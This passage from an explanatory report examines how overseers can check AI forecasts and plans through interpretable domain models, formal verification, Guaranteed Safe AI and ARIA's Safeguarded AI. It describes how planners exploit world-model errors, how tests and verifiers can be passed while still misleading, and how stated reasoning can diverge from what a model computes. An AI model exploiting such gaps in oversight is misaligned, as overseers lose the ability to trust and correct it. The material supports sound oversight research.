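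Without a bypass, the domain model must compute the forecast from the parameters. This gives parameters an advantage over written reasoning, which a model's answer need not follow. An overseer can also compare a parameter's value with outside measurements. But the network that chooses the parameters is as hard to interpret as any other. Parameters and written reasoning are more useful together, because an overseer can check whether they agree. The HydroAgent models' parameter changes, for example, did not always match their diagnoses.

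### Do people judge better when they see inside a model?

All of this assumes that people can make good use of the parameters. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the closest evidence, from four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the formula's coefficients.

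People who saw a formula with two coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than other people did, even though it was more accurate than they were. For apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, where the formula's price was much too high, people who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct it than people who did not. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted them. When a note pointed out the unusual apartments, the difference essentially disappeared.

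Concepts have had better results than coefficients. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 705 people either to spot fraudulent emails or to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model was right about 80% of the cases. The table shows how often participants were right:

| What participants saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
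| No model | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and six concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Overall, adding concepts to the answer made no statistically significant difference to the accuracy of people's judgements. Concepts did help with emails that the model got wrong: 68% of judgements were correct with fixed concepts, compared with 55% with the answer alone. About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding these people raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone. Those who made changes may have been more motivated, but excluding the rest made no difference for emails.

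One possible reason for the contrast with the apartment study is that a reader can check a concept such as "striped chest" against the picture, but can't tell whether a coefficient is right by looking at an apartment. Most parameters of a domain model are more like the coefficients, so a reviewer needs outside records to judge them.

Correcting a model's concepts can also fail to improve its answer. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 doctors with expertise in skin disease and 104 lay people playing blackjack, many of whom could adjust their model's concepts. When the lay people adjusted concepts, they agreed with the model more often (87% of the time, compared with 77%) but did not make significantly better decisions. The doctors made 93 adjustments, only 14 of which changed the model's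 diagnosis. In both groups, people often made the concepts more accurate but not the model's answer, apparently because the model weighted the concepts differently than they did.

None of these studies asked specialists to judge a forecast for new conditions using outside records, so a transport regulator with old fare data might do better. In the apartment experiment where people estimated each price before seeing the formula's prediction, those who saw the coefficients were better at correcting its mistakes. This suggests that a reviewer could take the easy precaution of writing down a plausible range for the cost coefficient before seeing the system's value.

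## Can plans be checked in the same way as predictions?

An AI system can use a domain model to choose actions as well as forecast results. An overseer can't fully check a forecast until the outcome is known, but can check a plan in advance by running it in the model and comparing the result with stated limits. For example, a city could require that a transport plan leave no more than 45% of commuters driving, and a program could reject any plan that exceeds this limit in the model.

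The parameters an AI system reports may play no real part in its forecast. Plans avoid this problem, because if the railway carries out exactly the plan that passed the check, it doesn't matter how the system came up with that plan. The domain model still has to be right, though, and its errors are more dangerous in planning than in prediction.

### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a railway wants as few people as possible to drive, and a planner compares three options using the commuter logit. The trains are not crowded now, and the logit has no term for crowding. The third option makes the trains faster by removing half their carriages. The resulting crowding would lower the train's utility by 0.75.

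| Plan | Predicted share driving | Actual share driving |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the fare from $2 to $1 | 50% | 50% |
| Cut the trip from 35 to 30 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| Run half-length trains that take 25 minutes | 38% | 56% |

The logit is exactly right about two of the three plans, and its average error is only 6 points. But the planner picks the third plan, half-length trains, because the logit is wrong about it, and that plan is the worst of the three. The city's check, with its limit of 45%, rejects both of the better plans and approves the half-length trains.

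The more plans a planner compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one it picks. Suppose many plans are equally good, and the model's estimates of them contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the planner picks the best-looking of 10 plans, that plan will look 7.7 points better than it is, on average. If it picks from 1,000, the average overestimate is 16 points. Random errors like these make the planner too optimistic, but it would still tend to choose good plans if some were better than others. The half-length trains are a worse case because the change that makes the plan look good also makes the model wrong.

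Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a related argument about training general-purpose AI systems. Optimizing an imperfect measure can eventually work against what the developer wanted, and they argue that nobody can tell in advance when this will start. An overseer of a planner can partly guard against this by allowing only actions similar to ones people have already tried. For example, the railway could rule out trains shorter than any it has run, although this would also rule out some good new ideas.

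### Formal planning problems

Planning researchers often describe a task in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the possible actions, what must be true before each one (its preconditions) and what each one changes. A problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal.

Suppose a robot arm can hold one block at a time. Block B is on top of block A, and the goal is to have A on top of B. Lifting a block has the precondition that nothing is on top of it, so a plan that starts by lifting A is invalid. A valid plan is to lift B, put it on the table, lift A and put it on B. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks plans like this with a program that checks each action's syntax, tests its preconditions against the current state, and confirms that the goal holds at the end.

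Such a check is exact, but it covers only what is in the files. If B is too fragile to hold A but the domain file does not mention fragility, the plan still passes.

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and co-authors argued that language models are poor planners but can help with planning if an external program checks their work, an arrangement they called LLM-Modulo. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) applies LLM-Modulo to robots. A language model proposes a solution, an engineered system tests it, and the model tries again if the test fails.

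Language models can also write the files and leave the planning to ordinary software. How much the check proves then depends on who wrote each file. *SokoBench* (2026) used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. People had written and verified the domain file, so the language models only had to describe each puzzle. A parser checked the description for errors, and a standard planner then found the best solution. The process ended after three failed attempts and was considerably slower than having the models solve the puzzles themselves. A language model could also put a box on the wrong square in its description, and the planner would then solve a different puzzle from the one intended.

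In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), GPT-4o wrote both files for a simplified version of a more detailed task. A validator and a planner could confirm that the simplified task was well-formed and solvable, but not that the simplification was sound, so a person reviewed the results. For example, if the simplified version of a truck delivery task leaves out fuel, a plan that is valid for the simplified task could strand a truck halfway.

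Error messages from validators and planners are still useful for repairs. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) turns them into small, targeted corrections and reports that a planner can then solve many more of the resulting problems. But a problem can be solvable and still describe the wrong task. The robot study therefore counts a plan as successful only if it also works in the correct version of the problem, which people had written beforehand, but an overseer facing a new task usually has no such version.

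### Games written as code

A language model can also write the domain model as an ordinary program. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a Google DeepMind study, tested this on ten games, four of which they had invented so that the language model could not have seen them before. Their system works as follows:

1. It records five games played with random moves.
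2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads these records and the rules in plain English, then writes a Python program that lists the legal moves in any position and calculates the result of each.
3. Automatic tests compare the program with the recorded games, and Gemini corrects any errors until the program passes or the budget runs out.
4. A standard search method, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the program to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move and concentrates on the most promising ones.

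The system beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves, in all five of the games that had no hidden information, including two of the invented ones. It also played about as well as a search that used the true rules.

Games with hidden cards or other secrets are harder, because the program must also work out what the hidden information might be. The table shows how accurate the programs were on games that Gemini had not used to write them:

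| Game | Invented for the study | Correct results of moves | Consistent guesses about hidden information | Average calls to Gemini | Beat or matched Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadranto | Yes | 100% | 99% | 6 | Yes |
| Hand of War | Yes | 98% | 94% | 144 | No |
| Leduc poker | No | 99.8% | 100% | 4 | Yes |
| Bargaining | No | 98% | 100% | 23 | Yes |
| Gin rummy | No | 75% | 54% | 500 | Yes |

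The program's accuracy was a poor guide to how well the system played. The system did worse than Gemini at Hand of War with a program that was 98% accurate, but at least as well as Gemini at gin rummy with one that was wrong a quarter of the time. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the gin rummy result to Gemini's poor play, since it often forfeited by not giving a valid move. They think the program made so many errors because gin rummy has a complicated, multi-stage scoring procedure.

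*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how a program can pass its tests and still mislead a planner. The experiment used one of DeepMind's invented games, in which players try to capture each other's general on a small board. It added a rule that after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided only 2.5% of games with random moves, but about half of the games between competent players.

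A program without the rule can pass a test based on random games. It was also correct in at least 98% of the positions that its own planner visited. But its planner won only 40.4% of games against a planner with the true rules, whereas two planners with the true rules each win about half. The few positions the program got wrong decided close games.

If a rule affects a fraction r of random games, the chance that N of them contain no example of it is

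(1 − r)^N

With r = 0.025 and N = 40, the chance of missing the rule is 36%. With 200 games it falls to 0.6%, so more testing would solve the problem for this rule. But 200 games would still miss a rule that matters in one random game in 10,000 98% of the time.

Aguilar Martín also had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs from rules that left out the 100-move limit. Nine passed the test because the limit had not affected any of their sample games, and these nine won only 34.5% of their games. When the samples included examples of the limit, the program failed the test, but the language models never worked out the missing rule from those examples. With complete written rules, all 20 programs passed and won 47.1% of their games. Completing the rules was therefore much more useful than providing more data.

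Smaller games had no such gap. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared a program with the true game in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no errors that could affect a planner.

In another test, which used a game built for the purpose, a program with a faulty way of inferring hidden information made no errors in 2,000 random games but lost every real one. Replacing just one of the random games with one played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. This suggests that an overseer should test a domain model on the situations a good planner would seek out, as well as on typical ones. This is easy in a game, where the model can be compared with the true rules, but a railway would have to run a few half-length trains to check its model.

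The same problem affects physical tasks. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) had three language models write programs to predict movement in simple simulations, one of which had two rooms with a wall between them. Of the 48 programs for that simulation, 43 let the agent pass through the wall, and the other five didn't represent the wall either. A planner using one of the 43 would choose the shortcut through the wall. Even so, in three of the four simulations, programs with lower prediction errors tended to produce better plans, so ordinary accuracy tests still have some use.

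Some developers call a program "verified" after much weaker tests. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) accept a program if it runs and never breaks certain stated conditions, such as stock never falling below zero. A program that removes two items from stock for every one sold could still meet that condition. When a small language model wrote the programs, all of them passed the check, but none was completely correct.

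Code has a clear advantage over asking a language model to predict each step. If a model is right 95% of the time at each step, it has a 36% chance of getting all 20 steps of a plan right, whereas a correct program makes no errors however long the plan is. In tests by Schwoebel and colleagues, who mostly work for a company that develops such programs, the code was exactly right in all 24 simulations of 20 steps, while step-by-step prediction was never right to the end.

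### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for checking plans is to do it for AI systems that act in the real world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe systems with three parts:

- A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI system or its output meets the specification, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

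The AI system can be a network that nobody understands, and a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof, so people don't have to follow it. They still have to trust the world model and the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. For the world model, the lowest levels are having no model or using a black-box simulator. Level 3 is a model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited, and Level 4 is a model that has been proved consistent with the laws of physics. A commuter logit that transport experts had checked thoroughly would come closest to Level 3. Ordinary testing of an AI system, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour, ranks too low as a verifier to give the strong guarantees Dalrymple and colleagues want.

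A plan can pass verification even when the forecast is very uncertain, because a world model can specify a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting exactly what people will do. The verifier then has to show that the plan is safe for all of them. Suppose a city wants to be sure that a $3 toll will leave no more than 55% of commuters driving, and it knows only that the cost coefficient is between −0.3 and −0.7. The logit model gives a driving share between 12% and 50%, so the toll meets the limit for any coefficient in that range.

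But the set has to include everything that might happen, and a narrow set may leave out what actually happens. If employers might refund the toll, up to 71% of commuters could drive, and the verifier has to reject the plan. A wide set may rule out every useful plan in this way.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for a world model that might be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model over n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

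(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Short plans are therefore easier to guarantee, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited time and then checking it again. But ε has to describe the situations the planner chooses, which may be much worse than average, as with the missing rule in Aguilar Martín's game.

They also recommend watching the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and having a trusted backup take over if it is.

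### Driverless cars

Driving is one of their examples. The specification would be a set of ranked driving rules, and the world model would describe the car, the road, the weather and other road users. Monitors would check that conditions still matched the model's assumptions. If they didn't, a backup system would follow a shorter list of essential rules, because switching off a moving car would be dangerous.

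Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, already uses a separate check on its cars' plans. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a large neural network turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning to a person, and a structured description of the scene in terms people understand, such as objects and the layout of the road. The system uses both to generate a trajectory, the car's planned path, and a separate onboard layer then verifies it. Waymo states that the structured descriptions make this kind of safety check possible.

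A simple version of such a check would compare the planned trajectory with the car's stopping distance. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop, so it has room if a pedestrian is standing 25 metres ahead. On a wet road that halves its braking, it needs 37.5 metres, and the check should reject any trajectory that relies on stopping before the pedestrian. But a dangerous trajectory will pass if the network fails to detect the pedestrian or the check uses the dry-road braking rate.

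Waymo's account shows that a company can combine a learned planner with a separate check in a commercial product. It does not explain which rules the check applies, how often it rejects a trajectory, or whether it can detect objects the main network missed. Waymo also reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This figure is for the whole system, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference is due to the check. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company published the account to build trust after several deadly incidents involving pets.

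### Can anyone write a good enough model?

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI mostly accept that proofs about a model are possible. They doubt that anyone can write an adequate model of the open-ended situations where advanced AI would be most dangerous.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Removing every software fault would therefore cut the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

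Biology is even harder to model. One application Dalrymple and colleagues propose is an AI system that verifies that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson argues that this would require simulating how a new virus affects the human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell that was much simpler than a human cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly describes the biology as far beyond current science in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

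A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that this misrepresents the proposal, which includes narrower goals such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That goal would need a list of forbidden sequences but no model of the body. The reply is fair for known pathogens, but it doesn't cover new ones, and the paper also includes the broader goal. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the UK programme described below, objected to Dickson's claim that supporters expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero. A specification can instead limit the probability of harm, though calculating that probability still takes a good model.

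Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the main objection and gave three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model weakens the guarantee rather than making it false. This works for uncertainty that someone thought to include, such as a range for the cost coefficient, but not for a refund that nobody considered.

They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, the world must be predictable enough for accurate models to exist. The theorem by Richens and colleagues, that capable agents must have learned to predict their environment, partly supports this. But people may be unable to read the agent's model. A verifier also has to rule out every route to disaster, while an attacker needs to predict only one.

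Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can dispute them. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it does not make the model accurate enough to support a guarantee.

Human behaviour is probably the hardest case. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to understand, and suggest using sets of possible behaviours instead. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the paper's co-authors, asked how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology. Suppose an AI system is going to send someone a persuasive message. If the set includes every possible reaction, some will be harmful, and the verifier will reject almost any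 message. If the set leaves some out, a capable system might find a message that causes one of the omitted reactions.

### Safeguarded AI

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. Its original aims were to show that AI could manage real systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

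The programme has since cancelled its plan to develop specialized AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for writing and checking formal models. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

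The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, it is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, but existing projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will finish. Energy grids and clinical trials remain among its longer-term goals. The programme is due to end in 2027.

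ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and does not say that modelling the physical world proved too hard. But with its new focus, the programme will provide less evidence about how hard such modelling is. Software is a much easier case, because programming languages have exact rules and a proof can cover every possible input. In an earlier US military programme, formally verified software withstood attacks by teams of expert hackers, including on a helicopter with people on board.

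Some of the difficulty remains even for software. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. A proof that a firewall blocks every unauthorized connection is useful only if someone has correctly defined which connections are authorized. The programme is therefore also funding tools that search for hidden assumptions and show reviewers unusual cases in which a specification might not mean what they intended.
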